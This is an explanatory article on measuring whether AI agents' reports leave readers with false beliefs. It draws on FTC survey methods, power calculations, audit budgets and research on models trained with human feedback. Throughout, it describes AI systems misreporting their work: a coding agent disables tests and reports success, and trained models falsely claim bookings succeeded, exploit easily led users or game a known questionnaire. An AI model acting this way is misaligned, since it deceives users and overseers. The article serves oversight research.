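Suppose 32% of readers of the coding agent's report say it implies that all 40 tests still run, and 12% of readers of a control report say the same. The *net take-away rate* is 32% − 12% = 20%. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the disputed wording gave the false message to at least 20% of readers. The true share is higher if the wording also kept some readers from getting the false message. About 63% (20 / 32) of the "yes" answers among the agent's readers would not have occurred with the control report.

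People's habit of agreeing with statements inflated "yes" answers by about 10% across a number of studies, according to *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter in a manual for US judges. The subtraction removes this inflation.

The belt's results were:

| Message | Real advertisement | Control | Net rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives users well-defined stomach muscles | 65.4% | 48.1% | 17.3% |
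| Takes inches off the waist | 58.1% | 42.4% | 15.7% |
| Causes weight loss | 43.0% | 28.1% | 14.9% |
| Is an effective alternative to exercise | 39.1% | 28.6% | 10.5% |
| Removes fat deposits | 22.9% | 19.0% | 3.9% |

In answer to the open question, 22.3% of the people who saw the real advertisement volunteered at least one message about a slimmer or fitter body.

### How high the net rate has to be

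The FTC accepted the four net rates from 10.5% to 17.3%. The 3.9% rate was not statistically significant, so it was not evidence about the message on fat deposits. Leibowitz cites court decisions that accepted 10% in 1987 and 9% in 1990. Leibowitz also cites an appeals court's 1973 remark that a finding of deception would be hard to overturn if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers.

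Even a higher rate of false belief may not count as deception. Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence* describes a dispute over "Havana Club" rum, in which a survey found that the name led 18% of consumers to think the rum came from Cuba or contained Cuban ingredients. The court set the survey aside because the label also said "Puerto Rican Rum", and in its view no reasonable person who read the whole label could be misled.

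The coding agent's operators could argue likewise that the log records the disabled tests. But under the FTC's policy, accurate text may not cure a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. The policy cites a 1962 case in which very few readers would have bothered to read the fine print. In a 1973 case, the text of an advertisement did correct its headline, but people had to read that text to enter the contest. The auditor should therefore find out how many users open the log, because if three in four never do, it is more like fine print than the front of a bottle.

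An auditor has no good reason to adopt 10% as a threshold, because misleading 2% of readers about deleted medical records could be far worse than misleading 30% about how long a program takes to run.

### How opponents attack the surveys

Lawyers often attack the wording of survey questions. Diamond and colleagues describe a dispute over a shampoo commercial that mentioned tests with more than 900 women, each of whom had tried only one shampoo. The survey asked how many "different brands" each woman had tried and offered the answers one, two, three, four, and five or more. Of those who answered, 95% chose two or more, but the word "different" and four of the five options suggested that answer.

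People can disagree about how to count the answers to open-ended questions. In a case about an orange juice advertisement, the plaintiff's expert counted 43% of respondents as thinking the ad showed the juice as freshly squeezed. The judge read the same answers and counted no more than 15%. A higher court reversed the decision on other grounds. An auditor can reduce the risk of such disputes by having two people sort the answers without knowing which report each respondent read.

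The belt company also complained that the survey had drawn on too broad a population, had excluded 81 people who couldn't remember the product's name, and had not removed the effect of what people already believed about such belts. The control advertisement was imperfect because it kept the product's name and some of the images. The FTC replied that this could only have helped the company, because a control that still conveys part of the false message lowers the net rate. That is right about the images, but the control's added line about massage could have raised the net rate by suggesting another purpose for the belt.

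The net rate depends heavily on the choice of control. No more than 5% of people said "yes" to any decoy. When the FTC subtracted this 5% instead of the control group's rate, the net rate for weight loss rose from 14.9% to 38%. Subtracting the decoy rate removes careless agreement, but not the effect of a brand name or earlier advertisements. An auditor who compares agents should therefore use the same kind of control for all of them.

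Advertising surveys also ask a different question from belief audits. According to an article in the National Law Review, they should ask what people think the advertisement says about the product, not what they themselves believe about it. A developer who has learned to distrust the agent might agree that its report implies that all 40 tests run, and still put the probability of that at 0.2. A net take-away rate of 20% could therefore occur with a much smaller change in belief. An auditor can ask both questions, starting with the one about belief.

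### True statements and omissions

Advertising law has long dealt with true statements that leave a false impression. Arnold & Porter's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012) describes a campaign that called Listerine mouthwash as effective as floss against plaque and gingivitis. The company had clinical data for this claim, but between 26% and 31% of consumers took the ads to mean that Listerine could replace floss, which the data did not support. A court stopped the campaign.

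Whether a true statement misleads can depend on the facts behind it. The Seventh Circuit's *Mead Johnson & Co. v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000) concerned a baby formula advertised as the first choice of doctors. The court imagined a survey in which 1.1% of doctors preferred this formula, 1% preferred its main rival, 0.9% preferred some other brand and 97% saw no difference. "First choice" would then be true, but perhaps misleading. In the real surveys, at least a quarter of the doctors ranked the formula first, so the court found the claim acceptable. Similarly, if the agent disabled 39 of 40 tests and the remaining one passed, "all tests pass" would be true of every test that ran.

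Omissions are harder to judge because every report leaves something out. The FTC treats an omission as misleading when the missing information is needed to prevent a false impression, but not just because it would have been useful. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

Suppose the coding agent reports only "the change is finished" and doesn't mention the disabled tests. The auditor can show one group this report and another group the same report with a sentence about the disabled tests added. If the groups' average belief in the false claim is 0.60 and 0.05, respectively, the omission left a large false belief in place. To find out whether relying on the silence was reasonable, the auditor can ask a separate group of developers whether they would expect an agent to mention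 disabled tests. If nearly all would, the omission is hard to defend.

### Averages that hide a misled minority

Suppose everyone in the comparison group puts the probability that all 40 tests run at 0.30. Among the report's readers, the 10% who are new to coding agents say 0.90. The other 90% find the report suspiciously brief and say 0.23. The average is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 0.30

so the report seems to have had no effect, although it badly misled one reader in ten. The mean squared error does rise, from 0.09 to about 0.13, but that doesn't show who was misled.

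The auditor should also compare the share of confident false beliefs in each group. If 12% of the report's readers and 2% of the comparison group answer above 0.8, then, unless chance explains some of the difference, the report moved at least 10% of its readers above 0.8. The auditor should give separate results for groups that might be easier to mislead, such as new users.

Under the FTC's policy, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people, or more sophisticated ones, aren't misled. When a practice mainly affects or targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers its effect on an ordinary member of that group. In a 1963 case, the FTC said the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. New users who take "all tests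 pass" at face value are making a much more natural mistake than that.

### Correcting one belief while creating another

An agent can also improve people's beliefs on one subject and worsen them on another. Suppose developers give a probability of 0.70 that the change will slow the program down and 0.30 that all 40 tests run, and both claims are false. The agent's report lowers the first probability to 0.05 and raises the second to 0.85. The total belief error falls from 1.00 to 0.90, so an auditor who added up the errors would give the agent credit. But if errors about the tests matter ten times as much, the weighted total rises from 3.70 to 8.55.

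A total is useful for deciding whether people are better off with the report than without it. It is a poor test of deception, because an agent could mislead people about tests and make up for it by being helpful about speed. Under the FTC's policy, an accurate main message doesn't excuse a misleading secondary one, and an auditor should likewise judge each statement separately. The agent's operators could reply that no report of reasonable length would have corrected the belief about speed without creating the false one about tests. The auditor can test this by writing such a report and showing it to another group.

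### Many questions, many false alarms

Judging statements separately means running many statistical tests, and some will seem to show an effect by chance. Suppose an audit covers 20 statements and the agent has no effect on any of them. If the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Testing each statement in four groups of users makes 80 tests and raises the chance to about 98%.

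The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 statements, each result has to reach the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the answers are related. The belt survey tested five messages, so each result would have had to reach the 1% level. The results for muscles, inches and weight did, but exercise reached only the 5% level and would have failed. The FTC could still have ruled against that claim, because it had already found that the advertisements themselves clearly made all the claims.

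The correction makes real effects harder to detect, so an auditor shouldn't apply it to every question that seems interesting. It is better to name one or two important statements in advance, along with any group of users that might be especially easy to mislead, and correct only for those tests. The auditor can treat a surprising answer to any other question as a lead, and put that question to new observers before accusing the agent.

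## How many people an audit needs, and what it costs

An audit that corrects for many tests has to question more people to detect the same effect. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. An auditor should calculate the power before collecting answers, because an audit with too few people will probably find nothing even if the agent is misleading them.

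### The formula for two groups

Suppose one group reads the agent's report and an equally large comparison group reads an open report of the same work. Each group needs

*n* = 2*s*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. Here *d* is the smallest shift in average belief that the auditor wants to be able to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation of the answers within each group, which measures how much people differ. The other two numbers set the standard of proof. In the usual 5% two-sided test, a difference between the groups is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An estimate falls short of the true shift by more than 0.84 standard errors only 20% of the time, so a true shift of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors gives 80% power. The standard error of the difference is *s*√(2/*n*), and setting *d* equal to 2.8 times that gives the formula.

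Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the first write-up of the conspiracy experiments, that an AI raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale. If *s* is 30, detecting a shift of that size takes 2 × 900 × 7.84 / 13.7² ≈ 76 people per group. Detecting a 2-point shift takes about 3,500 per group.

The auditor usually has to guess *s*. It would be about 29 if answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 50 if half the people said 0 and half said 100. Using 50 raises the number of people needed per group from 76 to 209. In the conspiracy experiment, the 13.7 points were 1.18 standard deviations of people's starting beliefs, so *s* was about 12 at the start, which would suggest 12 people per group. But the researchers had chosen people who were unsure, and 8% of those who heard arguments for the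 theory moved by 40 points or more, so the answers were probably more spread out afterwards.

A pilot study can replace a guessed standard deviation with an estimate. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of exercises for shoulder pain that planned for 91 patients per group, assuming a standard deviation of 24 points. A pilot with 24 patients gave an estimate of 17 points, which cut the number needed to 45 per group. But an estimate from 24 people is uncertain, and the true standard deviation could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 to 24 points.

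Stricter standards require more people. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and adds about a third to the sample. A Bonferroni correction for 20 statements replaces 1.96 with 3.02 and nearly doubles the sample.

To compare shares of people instead of averages, the auditor replaces 2*s*² with *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two groups. In the example of the misled minority, the two groups had the same average belief, but 12% of the report's readers and 2% of the comparison group answered above 0.8. Detecting that difference takes about 100 people per group.

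An audit that is too small also exaggerates the effects it detects. Suppose the true shift is 2 points and each group has 76 people. The audit has about a 7% chance of a significant result, and any significant result has to be at least 9.5 points, nearly five times the true shift. If the audit finds no difference, a shift of up to 9.5 points in either direction is still plausible. The auditor should report that range, because readers may take "no significant effect" to mean there was no shift.

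### When the agent misleads only occasionally

These figures assume that every report under test is misleading. Suppose instead that the agent misleads people in 1% of interactions, and moves their belief by 20 points when it does. If the auditor questions random users about their latest task, the average shift is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points. Each group then needs about 353,000 people, because the other 99% of the answers add only noise.

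For an agent that misleads at a rate *r* and then moves belief by Δ points, *d* is *r*Δ, so the required number grows with the inverse square of the rate:

| Share of interactions that mislead | Average shift | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20 points | 36 |
| 20% | 4 points | 882 |
| 10% | 2 points | 3,528 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 352,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 35 million |

Real rates can be near the bottom of this table. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had language models rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found that 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information. If each of these conversations moved a belief by 20 points, an audit of random users would need 61 million people per group. The researchers did not question users, so they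 could not measure the actual shift. In 0.048% of conversations, the transcript contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They regard this rate as a likely lower bound.

### Why 3,000 answers are not enough

A common rule of thumb seems to allow a much cheaper audit. If something happens once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 3,000 has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of including at least one such case. Drug-safety researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its true rate is about 3/*n*.

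The rule works when a single case is recognisable, but a false belief induced by an agent usually isn't, because some people are wrong anyway. Suppose 10% of users would hold a false belief about their task whatever the agent did, and the agent misleads one more in every 1,000. Among 3,000 users, about 300 would be wrong anyway, with a standard deviation of about 16 from chance alone, and the agent would add only three. Detecting that increase reliably takes about 1.4 million people per group, or about 163,000 per group if only 1% of users would be wrong anyway.

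Drug researchers have the same difficulty. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none of them had liver trouble, the rule would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a population, so they added a control group.

A small sample can show that an agent misled someone, if the auditor can trace one person's belief to what the agent wrote. If a developer says "all 40 run, it told me all tests pass", that answer is good evidence of one case, but the auditor can't tell from it how common such cases are.

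### Getting more from each person

If people also state the belief beforehand, adjusting for that first answer multiplies the required number of people by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between a person's two answers. With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so the 76 needed per group falls to 28, and the 353,000 falls to 127,000.

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between patients' answers before and after treatment in 20 medical trials, and the average was 0.50, which would reduce the number of people needed by only 25%. Those patients answered again between a week and two years later, and answers given a few minutes apart should correlate more strongly. But developers learn a lot from reading about the finished work, which could make their earlier answers a poor predictor of their later ones.

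The early question may also weaken the effect being measured. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated Clifford and colleagues' comparison of survey designs with 13,163 people and found, unlike the original study, that asking beforehand slightly but consistently shrank the effects. They still recommend it in most cases because the gain in precision usually outweighs the loss. An auditor can check whether it does. In the four-group example, the early question reduced the measured effect from 0.55 to 0.40, which multiplies the number of people required by (0.55 / 0.40)² ≈ 1.9. With a correlation of 0.8, the audit would still need about a third fewer people than without the early question, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would need 42% more. The calculation also assumes that the extra question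 doesn't make people drop out, a condition that *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out.

Another option is to have each person judge several reports. A statistics newsletter from the University of Geneva (2026) cites an estimate by Vickers that averaging repeated measurements could raise power by 30% to 70%. The gain is limited because answers from one person resemble each other. If any two of them have a correlation of *c*, the average of *m* answers has variance

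*s*² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) / *m*

If each person gives ten answers, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the variance falls to 37% of what it would be with one answer each, so 28 people per group are enough instead of 76. One person's ten answers give only as much information as 2.7 answers from different people. Even with unlimited answers from each person, the audit would need 23 people per group. An auditor who treated 280 answers from 28 people as coming from 280 people would greatly overstate how certain the result is.

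Each person could also read one misleading report and one open report, about different tasks, so that the auditor can compare each person's two answers. With the same correlation of 0.3, this takes 53 people in total instead of 152. But someone who has just read an agent's admission that it disabled some tests may be more suspicious of the next report.

An audit needs a range of reports as well as a range of readers. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across misleading reports, and the auditor uses only five of them. The standard error of the average effect can't fall below 10/√5 ≈ 4.5 points, however many people read them.

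### Questioning people about flagged interactions

An auditor can avoid most of the dilution by testing interactions that are likely to be misleading. Suppose a classifier reads the agent's logs and reports and flags 4% of interactions, and 20% of the flagged ones are misleading. The average shift among flagged cases is 0.20 × 20 = 4 points, and detecting it takes about 880 people per group instead of 353,000. To keep the comparison fair, the auditor randomly assigns people to see either the flagged report or an open report of the same work.

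Sharma and colleagues screened conversations in a similar way. A small, cheap model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, keeping almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, and a stronger model rated the rest. Choosing the right topic also helps, since about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

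The 4-point result describes flagged interactions only. To estimate the average over all interactions, the auditor has to question people about unflagged ones too and weight the two results by how common each kind is:

overall shift = 0.04 × (shift in flagged cases) + 0.96 × (shift in unflagged cases)

The reweighted estimate is valid but too imprecise to be much use here, because the second term has a standard error of about 1.4 points with 880 people per group reading unflagged reports. That is seven times the overall shift of 0.2 points.

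It is usually better to measure the rate of misleading reports separately from the size of their effect. An engineer checks 5,000 random logs and finds that 1% of the reports are misleading, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The auditor then shows misleading reports to 100 people and open ones to another 100, and finds a shift of 20 points, with a standard error of 4.2. Multiplying the two gives an overall shift of 0.20 points with a standard error of about 0.05, which is clearly different from zero. This takes 200 people instead of over 700,000. However, it works only for misleading behaviour that the engineer can recognise in a log, so the audit will miss false conclusions that readers draw from reports that look fine.

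### Stopping early

If an effect is large, the auditor may not need the full sample. But each time the auditor tests the results, there is another chance of a false alarm. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 8%. A standard correction, Pocock's, requires a difference of 2.18 standard errors at both tests instead of 1.96.

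For the 13.7-point shift, the corrected audit needs up to 84 people per group instead of 76. It has a 46% chance of stopping halfway, at 42 per group, so it uses about 65 on average. If the agent has no effect, the audit almost always runs to the full 84, so auditing an honest agent takes slightly more people than the 76 otherwise needed. The saving is modest, but finishing early can matter when a release is waiting.

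### Adding machine predictions

A language model can predict what a reader would believe for a tiny fraction of the cost of asking one, but its predictions may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* combines many predicted beliefs with a few human answers:

estimate = (average prediction for everyone) + (average of human answer minus prediction, among people questioned)

Suppose a model predicts an average belief of 0.70 for 10,000 readers of the coding agent's reports. The auditor questions 100 of them, chosen at random. Their answers average 0.85, but the model predicted 0.72 for them. The model was 0.13 too low for these people, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 0.70 + 0.13 = 0.83. Because the human answers correct the model's bias, the model can be wrong on average as long as it predicts which readers will believe more than others.

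The number of human answers this saves depends on *R*², the share of the variation in human answers that the predictions explain. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when predictions are plentiful, the number of human answers needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², so predictions that explain half the variation cut the number by about half. They describe this as the most that predictions can contribute to estimating an average. In a comparison of two groups, the variance of each group's estimate shrinks according to how well the model predicts answers within that group.

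In real surveys, the method has reduced the number of people needed only slightly. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tested it on 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They predicted people's answers from characteristics that the census also records. Using predictions from models trained on survey data was equivalent to surveying about 7% to 12% more people, and predictions from language models helped less. A 12% gain would reduce the 76 people needed per group to 68.

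An audit might do better, because its model can use information that is more informative than census data, such as how long someone has used the agent or whether they opened the log. It could also do worse if everyone in a group reads the same report and the model is given only that report. The model then makes the same prediction for all of them, so it explains none of the variation and saves nothing. The method helps most when people have read many different reports.

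Predicting answers with a model also doesn't solve the problem of rare deception. Even predictions that explained 90% of the variation would leave about 35,000 people to question in each group. With only 100 human answers and a 1% rate of misleading reports, there is a 37% chance that none of the people questioned saw a misleading report, in which case the auditor would learn nothing about how the model handles such reports. The savings from different methods also don't simply multiply, since a before-question and a model may explain much of the same variation.

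### What advertisers have learned

Advertisers have the same problem of finding a small average effect among people who vary widely. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 online experiments for large American retailers and brokerages, involving $2.8 million of advertising in total. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the typical 95% confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide.

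The working-paper version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why with a typical campaign. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, but the standard deviation of sales between people was $75. With these numbers, the formula for two groups gives 720,000 people per group. The ratio of effect to standard deviation is 0.35 / 75 ≈ 0.005, and for the agent that misleads in 1% of interactions it is 0.2 / 30 ≈ 0.007. Auditing random users for rare deception is therefore almost as hard as measuring the return on an advertisement. An auditor also has to obtain every answer separately, whereas the retailers had sales records for everybody.

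The same paper warns against replacing random assignment with a comparison between people who happened to see an advertisement and people who didn't. Advertisers target likely buyers, so the difference between those groups can be hundreds of times larger than the advertisement's effect. If users who read an agent's reports were one point more trusting than users who don't, that difference would be five times the 0.2-point effect.

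Surveys about advertisements are closer to a belief audit. In a service called Brand Lift, Google withholds an advertisement from some people, then asks both them and people who saw it a question about the brand. It publishes the total number of responses needed:

| Difference in positive answers | Total responses needed |
| --- | --- |
| More than 4 percentage points | 1,200 to 2,800 |
| 2 points | 4,100 to 11,000 |
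| 1 point | 20,000 to 45,000 |
| Less than 0.5 points | More than 180,000 |

By the formula for two groups, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 16,500 responses in total if about 30% of people answer positively, which is more than Google's figure. Most of the gap comes from Google's looser standard, which uses ranges that contain the true value 80% of the time instead of 95%. That standard may be reasonable for deciding whether to keep buying an advertisement, but it is a weak basis for accusing an agent of misleading people. Google also warns advertisers that results can fluctuate until the study is complete. In the United States, an advertiser has to spend at least $10,000 to get one such question, according to Google's *About Search Lift budget recommendations*.

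### Paying people, and the people who don't answer

Online panels are cheap for small audits. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and allows no less than $8. The platform charges companies a fee of 42.857% of participants' pay, and universities and non-profits 33.3%. MobLab's *How Study Costs and Service Fees are Calculated* gives similar rates, with a minimum of $8 an hour and a recommended minimum of $10, plus a percentage fee. At Prolific's recommended rate, ten minutes of one person's time costs a company $2.86. Two groups large enough to detect a 13.7-point shift would cost about $430, and two groups for a 2-point shift about $20,000. Detecting a 0.2-point shift would cost $2 million and require 700,000 people, more than most panels could supply.

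Panel members are poor substitutes for developers who use the agent at work. Those developers may expect far more than $12 an hour, and many will ignore the request. If 20% answer, the auditor must invite 760 people to get 152 answers. Wei and Zhu note that high response rates have become harder to sustain in surveys generally.

Extra invitations make up the numbers but don't remove the bias that arises if people who answer differ from people who don't:

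bias = (share who don't answer) × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

Suppose the 20% who answer put the probability that all 40 tests run at 0.70, while the busier 80% who don't answer would have said 0.85. The audit reports 0.70 when the true average is 0.82. The difference between the two groups being compared is still right only if non-response biases both equally. In a very large audit, with 353,000 people per group, the standard error is only 0.07 percentage points. If non-response bias differed between the groups by even 0.2 percentage points, it would look like a statistically significant effect of the agent.

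Prolific doesn't charge for people who abandon a study, but the auditor still has to count how many left each group.

### The cost of the truth, and a worked budget

Someone also has to find out what the agent did. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour takes half an hour to check a log, so each check costs $50. If 1% of reports are misleading, finding ten of them by checking logs at random takes about 1,000 checks and costs $50,000. If the engineer checks only the reports flagged by the classifier, about 20% of which are misleading, finding ten takes about 50 checks and costs $2,500, or $250 per misleading report.

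When reports are this expensive to find, it makes sense to have many people read each one. The most economical number of readers for each version of a report is

√[(cost of one report / cost of two readers) × (2*s*² / τ²)]

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect from one misleading report to another. With *s* = 30, τ = 10, $250 per report and $5.71 for two readers, this comes to about 28. Ten reports with 28 readers of the misleading version and 28 of the open version require 560 people, and can detect an average shift of about 13 points.

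| Item | How it is calculated | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | A model reads 1,250 logs at 10 cents each and flags 50 | $125 |
| Ground truth | An engineer checks the 50 flagged logs at $50 each | $2,500 |
| Pilot | 35 people for ten minutes | $100 |
| Main audit | 560 people for ten minutes | $1,600 |
| Staff time | 40 hours at $100 to write the questions and open reports, analyse the answers and correct false beliefs | $4,000 |
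| Total | | $8,325 |

These prices are assumptions, apart from the panel's rates, but the proportions are probably realistic. Participants account for about a fifth of the total. If the readers had to be developers at $60 an hour, participants for the pilot and main audit would cost $8,500 instead of $1,700, and the total would be about $15,000. Open-ended interviews would cost even more, unless an AI conducted them.

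This budget covers an estimate of how far the flagged misleading reports move people's beliefs. Finding out how often the agent writes such reports costs much more. Checking 5,000 random logs by hand would cost $250,000. Checking a larger share of the flagged logs than of the others, then reweighting the results, would give the same precision with about 1,800 checks, or $90,000. The cheapest option is to choose statements that a program can check. A short script can compare which tests ran yesterday and today for almost nothing per log, but it will find only the kinds of misleading behaviour it was written to detect.

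## Agents trained against a known questionnaire

A developer who has paid for a belief audit will want to use the results, either by training the agent to score better or by releasing whichever version scores best. Both uses make the audit less informative. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimize for it.

Choosing the version with the best score biases that score, even if no version has adapted to the questions. Suppose ten versions of the coding agent are equally misleading, and the auditor measures each with a standard error of 4.2 points, as in the earlier example with 100 readers per group. The best of ten such results is typically 1.54 standard errors better than average, so chance alone makes the chosen version look about 6.5 points less misleading than it is. Questioning new people about that version corrects the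 bias. Training against the questionnaire is harder to correct for because it changes what the agent does.

### Ten beliefs, three questions

Suppose an agent's report can leave readers with ten false beliefs. The agent gains one point from each, perhaps because satisfied users rate its work higher. The auditor always asks about the same three beliefs, and the developer subtracts *F* points for each one that turns out to be false. Misleading readers is then worth

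1 − *F* for a tested belief, and 1 for an untested belief.

If *F* is above 1, training pushes the agent to be honest about the three tested beliefs and to keep misleading readers about the other seven. Before training, all ten of the readers' beliefs are false, and the audit finds the three it tests. After training, seven are still false, and the audit finds none of them.

Training against a known questionnaire may not reduce the number of false beliefs. If a report has room for only three false impressions, and at first they are the three on the questionnaire, training can replace them with three others. The audit result then drops from 100% to 0%, although readers still hold three false beliefs.

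The agent might instead become honest about all ten beliefs, because honesty about three of them carries over to the rest. Readers' answers to the three original questions would be the same in every case, but their answers to new questions would differ. If the agent still misleads readers about seven beliefs and the auditor picks three of the ten at random to ask about, the chance of missing all seven is 1 in 120.

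### Better answers from readers who know no more

An agent can also improve its score by changing how people answer without informing them. A report that made readers doubt everything could lower their probability for a false statement from 0.85 to 0.5, cutting the squared error from 0.72 to 0.25. Including true statements in the questionnaire, as recommended earlier, would expose this. Readers who can repeat the right answer without understanding it are harder to detect. For example, a developer may know that three tests are "inactive" but not that the payment code is no longer being checked. A follow-up question about consequences would help.

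Schools have reacted to high-stakes tests in similar ways. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who found that stronger incentives may lead some teachers to alter answer sheets or teach the answers to specific test questions. Schools can also influence who takes the test. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio (2005) examined 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students. Schools tended to punish low-performing students more harshly at all times, but the gap grew substantially around test time, and only in the grades that took the test.

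An agent could affect who answers an audit without planning to. If the users it misleads most are also the ones who ignore surveys, training on survey results will reward it for misleading them. The auditor should therefore choose whom to survey from usage records and report how many did not answer.

### Training on human approval

Developers have long trained language models on human judgments, and two studies from 2024 show what can go wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to win approval for answers about long passages and for short programs. They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judge the models' work, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. Training barely improved the work, but it made people more likely to accept work that was wrong:

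| What the training rewarded | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that a model of human evaluators would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers that a model of general chatbot users would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

None of these rewards came directly from the people who later judged the work. The two simple tests, for example, stood in for students, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. Even so, the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote. Models that learned misleading habits from a substitute for human judgment therefore misled real people too. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

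The researchers also asked evaluators how confident they were but, as they acknowledge, did not use a proper scoring rule to set the payments. When evaluators judged programs, a judgment made with 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one made with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence. This makes the acceptance rates more trustworthy than the confidence ratings.

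*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users. In one task, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. This is similar to the ten-belief example, in which penalizing some false beliefs leads the model to mislead people about other things.

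In another task, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage harmful habits in users whose descriptions suggested they were easily led, even when such users made up only 2% of the total. It treated the others well, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. An audit of average beliefs could miss this, as in the earlier example of the misled minority.

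All these users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It does give auditors a reason to use reports that the agent wrote for its real users. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about individual paid annotators and so can't target their weaknesses.

### Training on a simulated listener's beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model directly on a measure of belief. In the task they used for training, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. There are five facts to get right: whether the house is big, whether it has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. Language models play both parts, and the buyer has no instructions to be suspicious. After each message from the seller, a language model estimates which of the five statements the buyer believes. The belief misalignment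 score is

*R* = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

where φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, *b*₀ and *b*ₙ are the buyer's beliefs before the conversation and after the seller's *n* messages, and ‖ ‖ means the sum of the five belief errors. A positive score means that the buyer ended up further from the truth. In one of the paper's examples, an honest seller removes two errors in three steps and scores −2/3 ≈ −0.67.

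The score can detect misleading omissions and vagueness. In another example, a salesperson answers a question about a laptop's touchscreen by praising its "responsive panel". The salesperson never says anything clearly false, but the customer ends up with three false beliefs. In these examples the method records each belief as either held or not held, so it misses changes in confidence.

The score's correlation of 0.788 with human ratings of deceptiveness was the highest of the five measures tested. It comes from 60 dialogues, 15 each from the house, nutrition advice, charity fundraising and bargaining tasks, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.87. The second-best measure, at 0.738, tracks how much the listener's beliefs change, regardless of whether they become more accurate. The human ratings may therefore partly reflect how influential the speaker was.

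One result casts some doubt on the score. On the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 when instructed to be honest and 0.47 when instructed to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the instruction to be honest may have backfired, but the score may instead be measuring something other than deception.

They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play the seller, using about 9,700 dialogues, and tested it on 2,400 others:

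| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard instruction-following version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to lower the score | 0.40 | 0.11 |

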